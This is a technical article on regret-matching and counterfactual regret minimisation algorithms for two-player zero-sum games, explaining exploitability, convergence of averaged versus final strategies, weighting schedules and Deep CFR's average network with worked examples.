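# Exploitability of averaged and final strategies in regret-minimisation algorithms for two-player zero-sum games

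## Regret matching, self-play and the measurement of exploitability

Regret matching is a rule for choosing actions in a repeated game. A player gives each action a probability in proportion to how much better that action would have done so far than the player's actual choices. When two copies of the rule play each other in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, the average of their strategies approaches optimal play. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends the rule to games with many moves and hidden cards. Much of the progress in computer poker relies on this family of algorithms. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, mention Cepheus, which came close to solving two-player limit Texas hold'em, and Libratus, which reached superhuman strength in the no-limit game.

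A run of such an algorithm produces a new pair of strategies at every iteration, often millions of pairs in all, and their quality varies a great deal. Judging which are good takes a little game theory.

### Matrix games and their values

In a matrix game the row player picks a row i, the column player picks a column j at the same moment, and the column player pays the row player the entry in row i and column j of a payoff matrix A. A negative entry means that the money flows the other way. Rock-paper-scissors has this matrix:

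| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy always picks the same action. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, so a row strategy x and a column strategy y are lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The vector Ay lists the expected payoff of each row against y, and Aᵀx lists the row player's expected payoff from x against each column. A best response to a strategy is any reply that gives the responding player the highest expected payoff against it. Some pure action is always a best response, because a mixture cannot have a higher expected payoff than the best action in it.

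A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. By the minimax theorem, a zero-sum game has a value v: the row player has a strategy that secures at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the column player has one that concedes at most v. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, and in its only equilibrium both players choose each action a third of the time. Other games can have many equilibria, but in zero-sum games these are interchangeable: one player's strategy from any equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other. *Student of Games* (2021) relies on this property. A single strategy can therefore be called good or bad without specifying the other player's strategy.

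### Exploitability and the duality gap

The exploitability of a strategy is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins against it, compared with the value of the game. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states the usual definition for player 1 as the value minus the worst payoff that any opposing strategy can inflict. In matrix notation the row player's exploitability is v − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ, and the column player's is maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − v. Each is zero exactly when the strategy belongs to an equilibrium. Adding the two makes v cancel, which leaves the duality gap:

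Gap(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ

The cancellation is useful in practice, since a program can compute the gap from two best responses without knowing the value of the game.

If both players always choose rock, then rock, paper and scissors earn the row player 0, 1 and −1 against the column player's strategy, so the maximum is 1. The row player's strategy earns 0, −1 and 1 against the three columns, so the minimum is −1. The gap is 1 − (−1) = 2, and each player can be exploited for 1 unit per game. If the row player instead mixes with probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the column player mixes evenly, every row earns 0 against the even mixture. The row player's strategy earns 0 against rock, −1/4 against paper and 1/4 against scissors. The gap is 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4, all of it because the row player chooses rock too often.

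Published exploitability values are not always directly comparable, because papers use different scales. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, add the two players' exploitabilities, as the formula above does, and note that some earlier papers report the average. *Student of Games* and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) divide the sum by two, so the same all-rock pair scores 1 instead of 2.

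*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007), which introduced CFR, measured exploitability in poker in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet used in the first two betting rounds, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. After two billion iterations, the paper's best strategy was exploitable for 2.2 millibets per hand in a simplified game, which grouped similar card holdings together to reduce limit hold'em from about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states to 1.65 × 10¹². In the full game, an opponent who distinguishes between the grouped hands might win considerably more. Zinkevich and colleagues considered calculating exploitability in the full game generally intractable, so they also tested their strategies in matches against other strong programs.

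### Regret and the matching rule

Linear programming can solve small zero-sum games exactly. Regret minimisation, which scales better, has the two players play each other repeatedly, each adjusting its strategy.

Suppose a player uses strategy xₜ in round t, and let uₜ(a) be the payoff that action a would have earned in that round. For the row player this is the vector Ayₜ, and for the column player −Aᵀxₜ. The instantaneous regret of action a is the difference between what a would have earned and what the mixed strategy did earn:

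gₜ(a) = uₜ(a) − (expected payoff of xₜ in round t)

The accumulated regret R_T(a) is the sum of the regrets for action a over rounds 1 to T. The player's regret is the largest of these sums, which is how much more the player would have earned by always playing the single best action in hindsight. A regret minimiser is any rule whose regret grows more slowly than T against every possible opponent, so that the regret per round shrinks to zero.

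Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, gave regret matching its name. The main procedure of their paper is not quite the one that game solvers use, though. It has a player either repeat the last action or switch away from it, with probabilities that depend on the regret for having played that particular action. The version that matters here appears in their discussion section, where they call it "particularly simple". It ignores the last action and looks only at total regrets. Writing [z]⁺ for the larger of z and 0, regret matching (RM) sets

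xₜ₊₁(a) = [Rₜ(a)]⁺ / (sum of [Rₜ(b)]⁺ over all actions b)

When no action has positive regret, the denominator is zero and the rule does not specify a strategy. Most implementations then use the uniform strategy. Hart and Mas-Colell's Theorem B shows that a player who follows this rule earns a long-run average payoff at least as high as any single action, played throughout, would have earned, no matter how the opponent behaves.

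Two iterations of rock-paper-scissors illustrate regret matching. Both players start with (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). If they started with the uniform strategy, which is the equilibrium, all regrets would stay at zero and neither strategy would change.

In round 1, rock would have earned 0 against this opponent, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4. The mixed strategy itself earns 0, so the accumulated regrets are (0, 1/4, −1/4). Only paper has positive regret, so both players switch to pure paper.

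In round 2 both players choose paper and again earn 0. Rock would have earned −1, paper 0 and scissors 1. Adding these to the earlier regrets gives (−1, 1/4, 3/4). The positive entries sum to 1, so both players enter round 3 with the strategy (0, 1/4, 3/4). The duality gap of the current pair over the three rounds is 1/2, then 2, then 1, so the algorithm moved the players away from an equilibrium they had started fairly close to.

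### Two changes to the rule

Scissors had a regret of −1/4 after round 1, and that small debt held it back in round 2's update. In a long run such debts can become enormous, and an action that turns good late must first work off everything it lost earlier. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, removed the debts. His variant, RM+, keeps a vector Q in place of R and resets its negative entries to zero after every iteration:

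Qₜ(a) = [Qₜ₋₁(a) + gₜ(a)]⁺

The next strategy is proportional to Qₜ. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes Tammelin as a hobbyist scientist and CFR+, the algorithm he built on RM+, as a drastic improvement on the state of the art.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, added a forecast. Predictive RM+ (PRM+) stores the same vector Q, but assumes when it picks the next strategy that the coming round will resemble the last one, and so counts the latest regret once more:

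xₜ₊₁(a) is proportional to [Qₜ(a) + gₜ(a)]⁺

The extra term affects only the choice of strategy. It never enters the stored vector, so a wrong forecast leaves no trace in Q itself. (Farina and colleagues write their updates in terms of losses instead of payoffs, which flips the signs.)

All three rules play pure paper in round 2 of the example above. They part ways in round 3:

| Rule | Stored vector after round 2 | Vector that sets the strategy | Strategy in round 3 | Gap when both play it |
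|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM | (−1, 1/4, 3/4) | (−1, 1/4, 3/4) | (0, 1/4, 3/4) | 1 |
| RM+ | (0, 1/4, 1) | (0, 1/4, 1) | (0, 1/5, 4/5) | 6/5 |
| PRM+ | (0, 1/4, 1) | (−1, 1/4, 2) | (0, 1/9, 8/9) | 14/9 |

The newer rules respond more strongly to recent outcomes. That makes them slightly worse in this example, but three rounds of a toy game are weak evidence about long runs. In Farina and colleagues' experiments on 18 benchmark games, CFR using PRM+ and weighted averaging was the fastest method in nearly all the non-poker games, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

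None of the three rules has a step size to tune. Multiplying every payoff in the game by ten would multiply all regrets by ten, leaving the ratios between them, and therefore the strategies, unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as particularly relevant in CFR, which runs a separate copy of the rule at each of many decision points whose payoffs may differ greatly in scale.

### Sampled play

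The calculation above used exact expected payoffs, so anyone who repeats it gets the same numbers. Another version needs less computation: it draws one action for each player from the current strategies and computes regrets from that single outcome. Neller and Lanctot (2013) give an example in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, a teaching text. A player draws rock and the opponent draws paper. The player's regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next strategy is (0, 1/3, 2/3). The player then draws scissors while the opponent draws rock. The accumulated regrets become (1, 3, 2) and the strategy becomes (1/6, 1/2, 1/3).

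If the player's second draw had been paper, which had a one-in-three chance, the regrets would have been (−1, 1, 0) and the next strategy would have been pure paper. Even with the same opponent actions, the algorithm reaches very different strategies depending on the player's random draws.

### Sequential games and the CFR iteration

Poker is awkward to treat as a matrix game because players act in turn and see only part of the state. Neller and Lanctot illustrate this with Kuhn poker, which uses three cards numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Players then pass or bet one more chip. A player who passes in response to a bet gives up the pot, and the higher card wins after two passes or two bets in a row.

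A history is a full record of the deal and the moves so far. An information set is a group of histories that the player about to act cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who holds the 2 and faces a bet does not know whether the opponent has the 1 or the 3. A strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each of the player's information sets. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six per player. One could write the game as a matrix by listing every plan that picks one action at each information set, but two actions at six information sets make 64 plans per player, and each further information set with two actions doubles the count.

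CFR avoids the matrix by running one regret minimiser at every decision point, which requires reach probabilities. The reach probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of all the moves that lead to it, including the deal. The counterfactual reach probability for a player leaves that player's moves out of the product, so it is the probability of reaching the history if the player always chose the moves that lead to it.

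In each iteration, the program first uses regret matching to turn the accumulated regrets at each decision point into a current strategy. It then walks through the game tree, carrying reach probabilities down and bringing expected payoffs back up from the ends of the game. An action's counterfactual value is the sum of its expected payoffs over all histories in the information set, each weighted by its counterfactual reach probability. The program subtracts the current strategy's counterfactual value from the action's to get the action's regret, then adds that regret to the running total.

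In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, all strategies are uniform. When player 1 holds the 2, has passed, and faces a bet, player 2 has either the 1 or the 3. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player 2 bets half the time, so each of the two histories has counterfactual reach 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, which excludes player 1's own probability of passing. Calling wins 2 chips against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3, for a counterfactual value of 0. Folding loses 1 chip either way, for a value of −1/6. The uniform strategy has the average of these values, −1/12. Calling therefore has regret 1/12 and folding has regret −1/12, so player 1 will always call here in iteration 2.

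Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game never exceeds the sum of the positive regrets at that player's decision points, so the program can minimise regret at each point separately.

Averaging strategies also requires reach probabilities, since the average strategy at a decision point weights each iteration's strategy by the probability that the player's own moves led there in that iteration. In the Kuhn example, the first iteration also gives player 1 a positive regret for betting the 2 at the outset, so in iteration 2 player 1 always makes that bet and never reaches the point just described. The iteration 2 strategy at that point, which is to always call, gets weight zero, and the average strategy there remains half call, half fold. An unweighted average of the two iterations would call with probability three quarters.

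Programs also differ in the order of their updates. With simultaneous updates, both players compute their new strategies from the previous iteration. With alternating updates, the second player responds to the first player's new strategy, which often speeds up convergence in practice.

### Four candidate outputs

The time-averaged strategy (or average iterate) is the mean of all the strategies from one run. The mean can be uniform or give more weight to later iterations. CFR+ weights iteration t in proportion to t, and Farina and colleagues used t². The final strategy (or last iterate) is the one in use when the run ends. The best iterate is the strategy pair from the iteration with the smallest duality gap. In the three rounds of RM above, the uniform average is (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) for both players, with a gap of 2/3. The final pair has a gap of 1, and the best iterate is the opening pair, with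 a gap of 1/2.

Finding the best iterate requires computing best responses repeatedly during the run, which is slow in a large game and may be impossible in a very large one.

The cross-run average is the average of the final strategies from many runs that differ only in their random seed. It makes sense only for sampled versions of the algorithms, because without sampling, runs from the same starting point are identical and their average is the final strategy.

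These outputs can differ widely in exploitability and in the computation they require. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, point out that bad early iterates make the average worse, and that averaging may not be possible when neural networks represent the strategies. The final strategy needs no averaging, but Neller and Lanctot write that the point about CFR they see misunderstood most often is that the average converges to equilibrium and the final strategy does not. A year later, Tammelin reported that with CFR+ the current strategy either converged in his tests or "almost" did, so the averaging step could be skipped.

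## Why the time average approaches equilibrium

Neller and Lanctot warn that CFR's average strategy converges but its final strategy need not. The average converges because, when both players update simultaneously, their regrets after T rounds sum to exactly T times the duality gap of their average strategies. The gap therefore goes to zero under any pair of update rules whose regrets grow more slowly than T.

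### From two regrets to one gap

Let pₜ be the row player's expected payoff in round t, when the players use xₜ and yₜ. The column player's payoff is then −pₜ, and the two regrets are

Reg_row = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ − Σₜ pₜ

Reg_col = Σₜ pₜ − minⱼ Σₜ (Aᵀxₜ)ⱼ

Adding the two lines cancels Σₜ pₜ, which appears once with each sign. This step requires a zero-sum game. In other games the players' payoffs do not cancel, and regret minimisation leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition under which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action.

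The next step uses linearity. A row's total payoff against y₁, …, y_T is T times its payoff against their average ȳ, and the same holds for columns and the average x̄. Therefore

Reg_row + Reg_col = T × [maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx̄)ⱼ] = T × Gap(x̄, ȳ)

This holds for the three rounds of rock-paper-scissors in the previous section. In round 3 both players use (0, 1/4, 3/4), against which rock earns 1/2, paper −3/4 and scissors 1/4. Adding these to the accumulated regrets from the first two rounds, (−1, 1/4, 3/4), gives (−1/2, −1/2, 1). Each player's regret is the largest entry, 1. The two players' regrets sum to 2, three times the average pair's gap of 2/3.

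Researchers often call this result a folk theorem. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) credits the link between regret and equilibrium to Freund and Schapire (1999). *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) points out that the sum of the players' regrets is never negative, because a duality gap is never negative. One player's regret can still be negative if the other's is positive and at least as large in magnitude.

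Simultaneous updates matter because both players' regrets must refer to the same strategy pairs (xₜ, yₜ), and under alternating updates they do not. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) discusses the resulting flaw in the original correctness proof of CFR+.

In a sequential game, the probability of reaching a given end of the game is a product of probabilities at several decision points, so the expected payoff is not linear in those probabilities. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*, use the standard remedy, the sequence form, which gives each action the probability that the player makes that move and all of the player's earlier moves leading up to it. The expected payoff is linear in these probabilities, so they are the ones to average. Converting the average back to probabilities at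 each decision point gives the weighting by reach probability used in the Kuhn poker example.

### The regret of regret matching grows like √T

It remains to show that regret matching keeps regret small. The proof follows a single number, the sum of the squared positive regrets:

Φₜ = Σₐ ([Rₜ(a)]⁺)²

Suppose that the player has n actions and that no two payoffs in the game differ by more than Δ, so every instantaneous regret gₜ(a) lies between −Δ and Δ. In round t each accumulated regret changes by gₜ(a). Its new positive part is at most the absolute value of [Rₜ₋₁(a)]⁺ + gₜ(a), because replacing a negative old regret by zero can only raise the total. Squaring and adding over the actions gives

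Φₜ ≤ Φₜ₋₁ + 2 Σₐ [Rₜ₋₁(a)]⁺ gₜ(a) + Σₐ gₜ(a)²

The middle term is zero. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to [Rₜ₋₁(a)]⁺, so this term is a multiple of Σₐ xₜ(a) gₜ(a). That sum is the strategy's expected payoff minus itself. (If no action has positive regret, every part of the term is already zero.) The last term is at most nΔ². After T rounds Φ_T is therefore at most nΔ²T, and since no single regret can exceed the square root of Φ_T,

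regret ≤ Δ√(nT)

Geometrically, each round's regret vector is at right angles to the vector of positive regrets the player has already accumulated. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding T such vectors leads only about √T times as far from the origin as one vector, whereas T vectors in the same direction would lead T times as far.

The argument holds however the opponent behaves. It also covers RM+, with Q in place of [R]⁺, because Q is never smaller than the true regret. Nguyen and colleagues cite a √T bound for PRM+ as well.

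Combining the bound with the identity gives, for a game with m rows and n columns,

Gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ Δ(√m + √n) / √T

In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 2 and the right-hand side is about 6.9/√T. A guaranteed gap of 0.01 needs 480,000 rounds, and halving the guaranteed gap quadruples the number of rounds needed.

### An iteration count for Kuhn poker

*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) applies the bound above to each decision point in CFR. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that a player's total regret is at most the sum of these bounds, so a player with k decision points and at most n actions at each has regret of at most kΔ√(nT).

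In Kuhn poker, k is 6, n is 2, and payoffs range from −2 to 2 chips, so Δ is 4. Each player's regret is at most 24√(2T), and the gap of the average strategies is at most 48√2/√T. By this bound, 46 million iterations are enough to reduce the gap to 0.01 chips per hand. The bound is loose even for the worst case, because a player holds any particular card only a third of the time, so the counterfactual values of two actions at one decision point differ by at most 4/3. Using 4/3 in place of 4 reduces the number of iterations to about 5.1 million.

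People who use these algorithms stop much sooner. Brown and Sandholm, discussing games much larger than Kuhn poker, write that users usually stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations.

### Bad strategies with a perfect average

The identity gives no information about any single pair (xₜ, yₜ). In matching pennies, two players each show heads (H) or tails (T). The row player wins 1 if the coins match, and the column player wins 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses H and T with probability 1/2 each.

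Suppose play cycles through (H,H), (H,T), (T,T) and (T,H), with the row player's choice listed first. The loser of each round switches in the next. Each of these pairs has a gap of 2, the largest possible in this game, because a best-responding opponent would beat either player every time. Yet after four rounds each player has shown heads twice and tails twice, so the averaged strategies are the equilibrium and their gap is 0. Each player's regret is also 0, because each has won two rounds and lost two, and would have done exactly as well by always showing heads or always showing tails.

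If the run stops partway through a cycle, the gap of the averages is exactly 2/T. The average therefore converges quickly throughout the run, even though no individual strategy improves.

### Worst-case rates and measured rates

An adversary who chooses the payoffs in every round can force regret of order √T on any rule, so the bound has the right order for arbitrary opponents. In self-play, though, the payoffs come from another learner whose strategy may change only gradually. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that the last payoff vector is then a good forecast of the next one, that predictive rules use this forecast, and that some of these rules reach a gap of order 1/T.

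Uniform averages cannot converge faster than 1/T in the worst case, partly because the strategy from round 1, which a player chooses without any information about the payoffs, keeps a weight of 1/T. Tsuchiya proved a sharper version in November 2026. For every pair of deterministic learning rules, there is an m × n payoff matrix with entries between −1 and 1 on which the averaged strategies have a gap of at least log₂(min{m, n})/(12T) whenever T ≥ log₂(min{m, n}). With 1,024 actions per player, the gap is at least 0.0008 after 1,000 rounds.

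Tsuchiya's proof builds the matrix while the two rules are running. After each round it adds a term that leaves all earlier payoffs unchanged, so the rules would make the same choices if they faced the finished matrix from the start. Each addition also raises a lower bound on the sum of the regrets by 1/3. The construction uses up about half of the remaining actions each time, so the number of additions grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. The resulting game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the difficulty does not come from finding the right mixture.

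RM+ and PRM+ sometimes fall well short of 1/T. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, found this in a game with only three actions per player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Convergence slowed after about 10,000 iterations. Over the last million iterations, the gap of the linearly weighted average shrank like T^−0.497 for RM+ and T^−0.496 for PRM+, close to the 1/√T rate of the worst-case bound.

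With PRM+, the column player accumulated regret close to √T because the row player's regret stayed near zero. PRM+ computes a strategy by dividing a stored vector by its sum, so when the vector is close to zero, a small update can change the strategy completely. The row strategy therefore jumped about periodically, which did the row player no harm but made the column player's payoffs hard to predict. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm have since designed a variant of PRM+ that reaches a 1/T convergence rate.

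The slowest case previously known for CFR+ was a game with two actions per player, in which Farina, Kroer and Sandholm measured a convergence rate of T^−0.74 over the first 20,000 iterations. Other learning rules also have slow cases. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that in matching pennies, gradient descent with a fixed step size can accumulate a total regret of about n/2 by round n(n+1)/2, which is roughly √(T/2) after T rounds.

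Convergence is faster than the worst case in most benchmark games, and CFR+ often converges at 1/T or faster. One reason is that the proof allows Φ to grow by the full nΔ² in every round. In practice, as the strategies stabilise, the good actions have almost equal payoffs and the bad ones have negative regrets that add nothing to Φ, so Φ grows much more slowly. The CFR bound also adds up the worst cases of all decision points, including those the players rarely reach.

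With uniform averages and simultaneous updates, the gap is exactly the total regret divided by T, so after the same number of iterations the algorithm with the larger total regret must also have the larger gap. This equality does not apply to CFR+, which alternates its updates and returns a linearly weighted average. In Leduc poker, a small two-round game with 390 decision points per player, Farina and colleagues found that CFR+ had a larger total regret than another algorithm but a smaller gap, which they could not explain.

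### Giving later iterations more weight

The identity has a weighted version. If round t counts wₜ times, in the regrets as well as in the averages, the weighted regrets add up to the total weight times the gap of the weighted averages. What needs proof is that the weighted regrets stay small. Brown and Sandholm prove this for RM+ and any weights that never decrease. The core of the argument fits on one line, because each regret gₜ(a) is at most the increase Qₜ(a) − Qₜ₋₁(a) in the stored vector:

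Σₜ wₜ(Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁) = w_T Q_T − Σₜ<T (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)Qₜ ≤ w_T Q_T

The inequality holds because Q is never negative. This argument does not apply to plain RM, whose accumulated regrets can be far below zero, so subtracting their sum could increase the total.

With linear weights (wₜ = t), the last round's share of the total weight is 2/(T+1), so the bound is about twice as large as for a uniform average. With weights t^q, the bound is about q + 1 times as large. *Increasing iterate averaging for solving saddle-point problems* (Gao, Kroer and Goldfarb, 2019) proves the same factor of q + 1 for a range of gradient-based methods that converge at 1/T.

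So weighting never helps in the worst case. It can still help in other cases because early strategies tend to be much worse than later ones, which the bounds ignore. Two artificial runs of 1,000 rounds show how much this can matter. In one, both players choose rock in round 1 of rock-paper-scissors and play the equilibrium from then on. The other is the matching pennies cycle, which never settles.

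| Weight of round t | Share of weight on the last 100 rounds | Gap of the average, one bad first round | Gap of the average, endless cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 10% | 0.002 | 0 |
| t (linear) | 19% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |
| t² (quadratic) | 27% | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.003 |
| t²⁵ | 94% | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 0.026 |

With uniform weights, a single bad round at the start limits convergence to a rate of 1/T, even though every later strategy is perfect. Putting heavier weights on later rounds removes the effect of that round almost immediately. In the cycle, heavier weights make the average worse because it then depends mostly on the most recent rounds, which never balance exactly. This effect grows roughly in proportion to q + 1, as the bounds suggest.

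Experiments mostly resemble the first run. Gao and colleagues found that averages with increasing weights beat uniform averages by orders of magnitude on all their test problems, which included matrix games, sequential games, market equilibria and image denoising. In the games, they also beat the final strategies. The algorithm runs as before, and only the averaging changes. Brown and Sandholm found that CFR+ converged faster with quadratic weights than with the original linear ones.

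### Discounted CFR and hyperparameter schedules

Weighting the average does not correct the accumulated regrets, and an early mistake can affect these for much longer than it affects the average. Brown and Sandholm give the example of three actions that always pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The uniform strategy of the first iteration earns about −333,333, so the first two actions have regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. CFR+ then plays each of them about half the time, and the regret of the action that pays 0 at first drops by only half a unit per iteration. CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to reach the point where it always chooses the best action.

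The geometry of the regret proof explains this number. Each step is at right angles to the accumulated vector, so the two regrets move along a circular arc of radius 333,333 × √2, or about 471,400. The time to reach the end of the arc almost exactly equals the radius.

Linear CFR, one of Brown and Sandholm's variants, weights iteration t by t in both the regrets and the average. It needs 970 iterations in this example, because the weights from 1 to 970 add up to about 471,000 and the algorithm follows the same path in increasingly large steps.

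Discounted CFR (DCFR) generalises this with three parameters. After iteration t, it multiplies

- positive accumulated regrets by t^α/(t^α + 1),
- negative accumulated regrets by t^β/(t^β + 1),
- the running sum of strategies by (t/(t+1))^γ.

A constant γ weights iteration t by t^γ in the average. Brown and Sandholm recommend α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2, which halves negative regrets in every iteration. The worst-case bound is weaker than CFR's by a constant factor.

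The tests of these variants used four late-stage situations from no-limit Texas hold'em, all generated by Libratus, and a five-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. DCFR matched or beat CFR+ in all of them, usually by a factor of 2 or 3, though the two were practically identical in Goofspiel. Linear CFR did best in the poker situations with only $500 in the pot and up to $20,000 left to lose, where a bad bet is very expensive. Over long runs it fell behind CFR+. Discounting also helped when the program sampled parts of the game tree, where CFR+'s changes to CFR bring no improvement.

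Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm argue in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* (AAAI 2026) that γ = 2 is far too mild. With this value, the factor (t/(t+1))^γ passes 0.9 after 19 iterations, and from then on each step removes less than a tenth of the running sum. An earlier method, Dynamic DCFR, trained a reinforcement learning agent to adjust the parameters during the run. Training took 24 hours on 200 processor cores, and the method's factor reached 0.9 after 47 iterations.

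Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent with a formula. In a run of n iterations they set

γ = 30 − 5t/n

so that γ falls from 30 to 25, and the factor does not reach 0.9 until iteration 272. A milder schedule falls from 15 to 10 and gets there at iteration 136. In DCFR they also vary α and β, which matter much less. The changes take fewer than 15 lines of code, but the user has to fix the number of iterations in advance.

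They compared these schedules with DCFR, Dynamic DCFR, PCFR+ and a dynamic version of PCFR+ on ten games, running each for 1,000 iterations. On average, PCFR+ with the steeper schedule reached an exploitability 12.5 orders of magnitude lower than the best of the four older methods, and PCFR+ with the milder schedule reached one 5.4 orders lower. DCFR with the steeper schedule beat Dynamic DCFR by an average of 3.1 orders of magnitude. However, the worst-case bound grows in proportion to the largest γ plus one, so raising the largest γ from 2 to 30 makes the guarantee about ten times weaker.

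Average exponents hide large differences between games. PCFR+ with the steeper schedule did extremely well in Battleship and in Liar's dice with four-sided dice, where its exploitability was still falling exponentially at iteration 1,000. In Leduc poker, a larger version of Leduc and Liar's dice with six-sided dice, DCFR with the same schedule was more than ten times better than PCFR+. Zhang and colleagues recommend DCFR with this schedule for large poker games.

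Putting too much weight on recent iterations can also worsen results. In Kuhn poker, Battleship and several other games, DCFR's results first improved and then worsened as the starting value of γ rose from 10 to 50. In one version of Goofspiel, keeping γ at 30 throughout, instead of letting it fall, gave the worst result of all the schedules tested.

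## Storing, approximating and playing the average strategy

A program has to compute, store and play the average strategy, whatever weights it gives to its iterations. In rock-paper-scissors, the average strategy is three numbers. In a sequential game, the average is easy to compute incorrectly, and in a large one it may be too big to store.

### Averaging by reach probability

Suppose a player first chooses L or R and, after L, chooses a or b. Iteration 1 plays L with probability 0.9 and then always a. Iteration 2 plays L with probability 0.1 and then always b. Averaging the second choice directly gives a with probability 0.5. Weighting each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching that choice, as in the Kuhn poker example, gives 0.9 instead:

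(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

The mistake can cause large losses. Suppose an opponent who sees neither choice guesses the outcome, winning 10 chips for correctly naming "L then a", 90 for "L then b", 9 for "R", and nothing for a wrong guess. The value of this game is 4.5 chips to the guesser, and the reach-weighted average happens to be the player's equilibrium strategy.

| Strategy | L then a | L then b | R | Best guess wins | Exploitability |
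|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Iteration 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Reach-weighted average | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Unweighted average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 18 |

The unweighted average is four times as exploitable as either strategy it averages, because it plays "L then b" a quarter of the time and they each play it at most a tenth of the time.

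In symbols, if πₜ(I) is the player's own probability of reaching decision point I in iteration t, and wₜ is the weight of that iteration, the average strategy is

σ̄(I, a) = Σₜ wₜ πₜ(I) σₜ(I, a) / Σₜ wₜ πₜ(I)

This definition has not changed since 2007. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to search for better CFR variants, starts from it.

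### The second table

CFR keeps a running total of the formula's numerator for every action at every decision point. The denominator is the sum of the numerators, so it needs no storage. These totals fill a table the same size as the regret table. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) identifies the two tables as the obstacle to using CFR directly in large games. Limit Texas hold'em has over 10¹⁴ decision points. With up to three actions at each and four bytes per number, each table would take about a petabyte without compression.

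Storing every strategy and averaging them later would take even more memory, since each one is a table of the same size. Grouping similar hands together, as Zinkevich and colleagues did, shrinks both tables but gives a strategy for a simplified game. The other option is to approximate the tables.

### Deep CFR's average network

Deep CFR (Brown et al., 2019) replaces both tables with neural networks. Each network is a function with a fixed number of adjustable parameters that takes a description of a decision point and returns one number per action. The networks in the main experiments had 98,948 parameters, while the game, a version of poker called flop hold'em, had over a billion decision points. Each player has a value network that approximates the regrets, and the program retrains it from scratch in every iteration. The program trains a separate policy network, which approximates the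 average strategy, once at the end of the run.

Deep CFR collects the data for its policy network during the run. In each iteration it explores only part of the game tree, using external sampling. Each pass tries every action of one player, the traverser, and draws a single random action for the opponent and for chance. Whenever a pass reaches one of the opponent's decision points, Deep CFR stores the opponent's current action probabilities and the iteration number.

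The weights come out right automatically if the program stores the opponent's probabilities rather than the traverser's. The program draws the opponent's moves from the opponent's own strategy, so a decision point appears in the data in proportion to the opponent's probability of reaching it. The probability of the deal also matters, but it is the same in every iteration. In the example above, about 90 of every 100 passes in iteration 1 would reach the second choice and store "always a", and about 10 of every 100 in iteration 2 would reach it and store "always b". The mean of the stored strategies therefore plays a with probability 0.9. Storing the traverser's probabilities would give the wrong mean, because the pass visits the traverser's decision points however unlikely the traverser's strategy makes them.

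At the end, the program trains the policy network to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the stored probabilities, weighting data from iteration t by t. The weighted mean minimises a weighted squared difference, so a network that fitted perfectly would return the linearly weighted average strategy.

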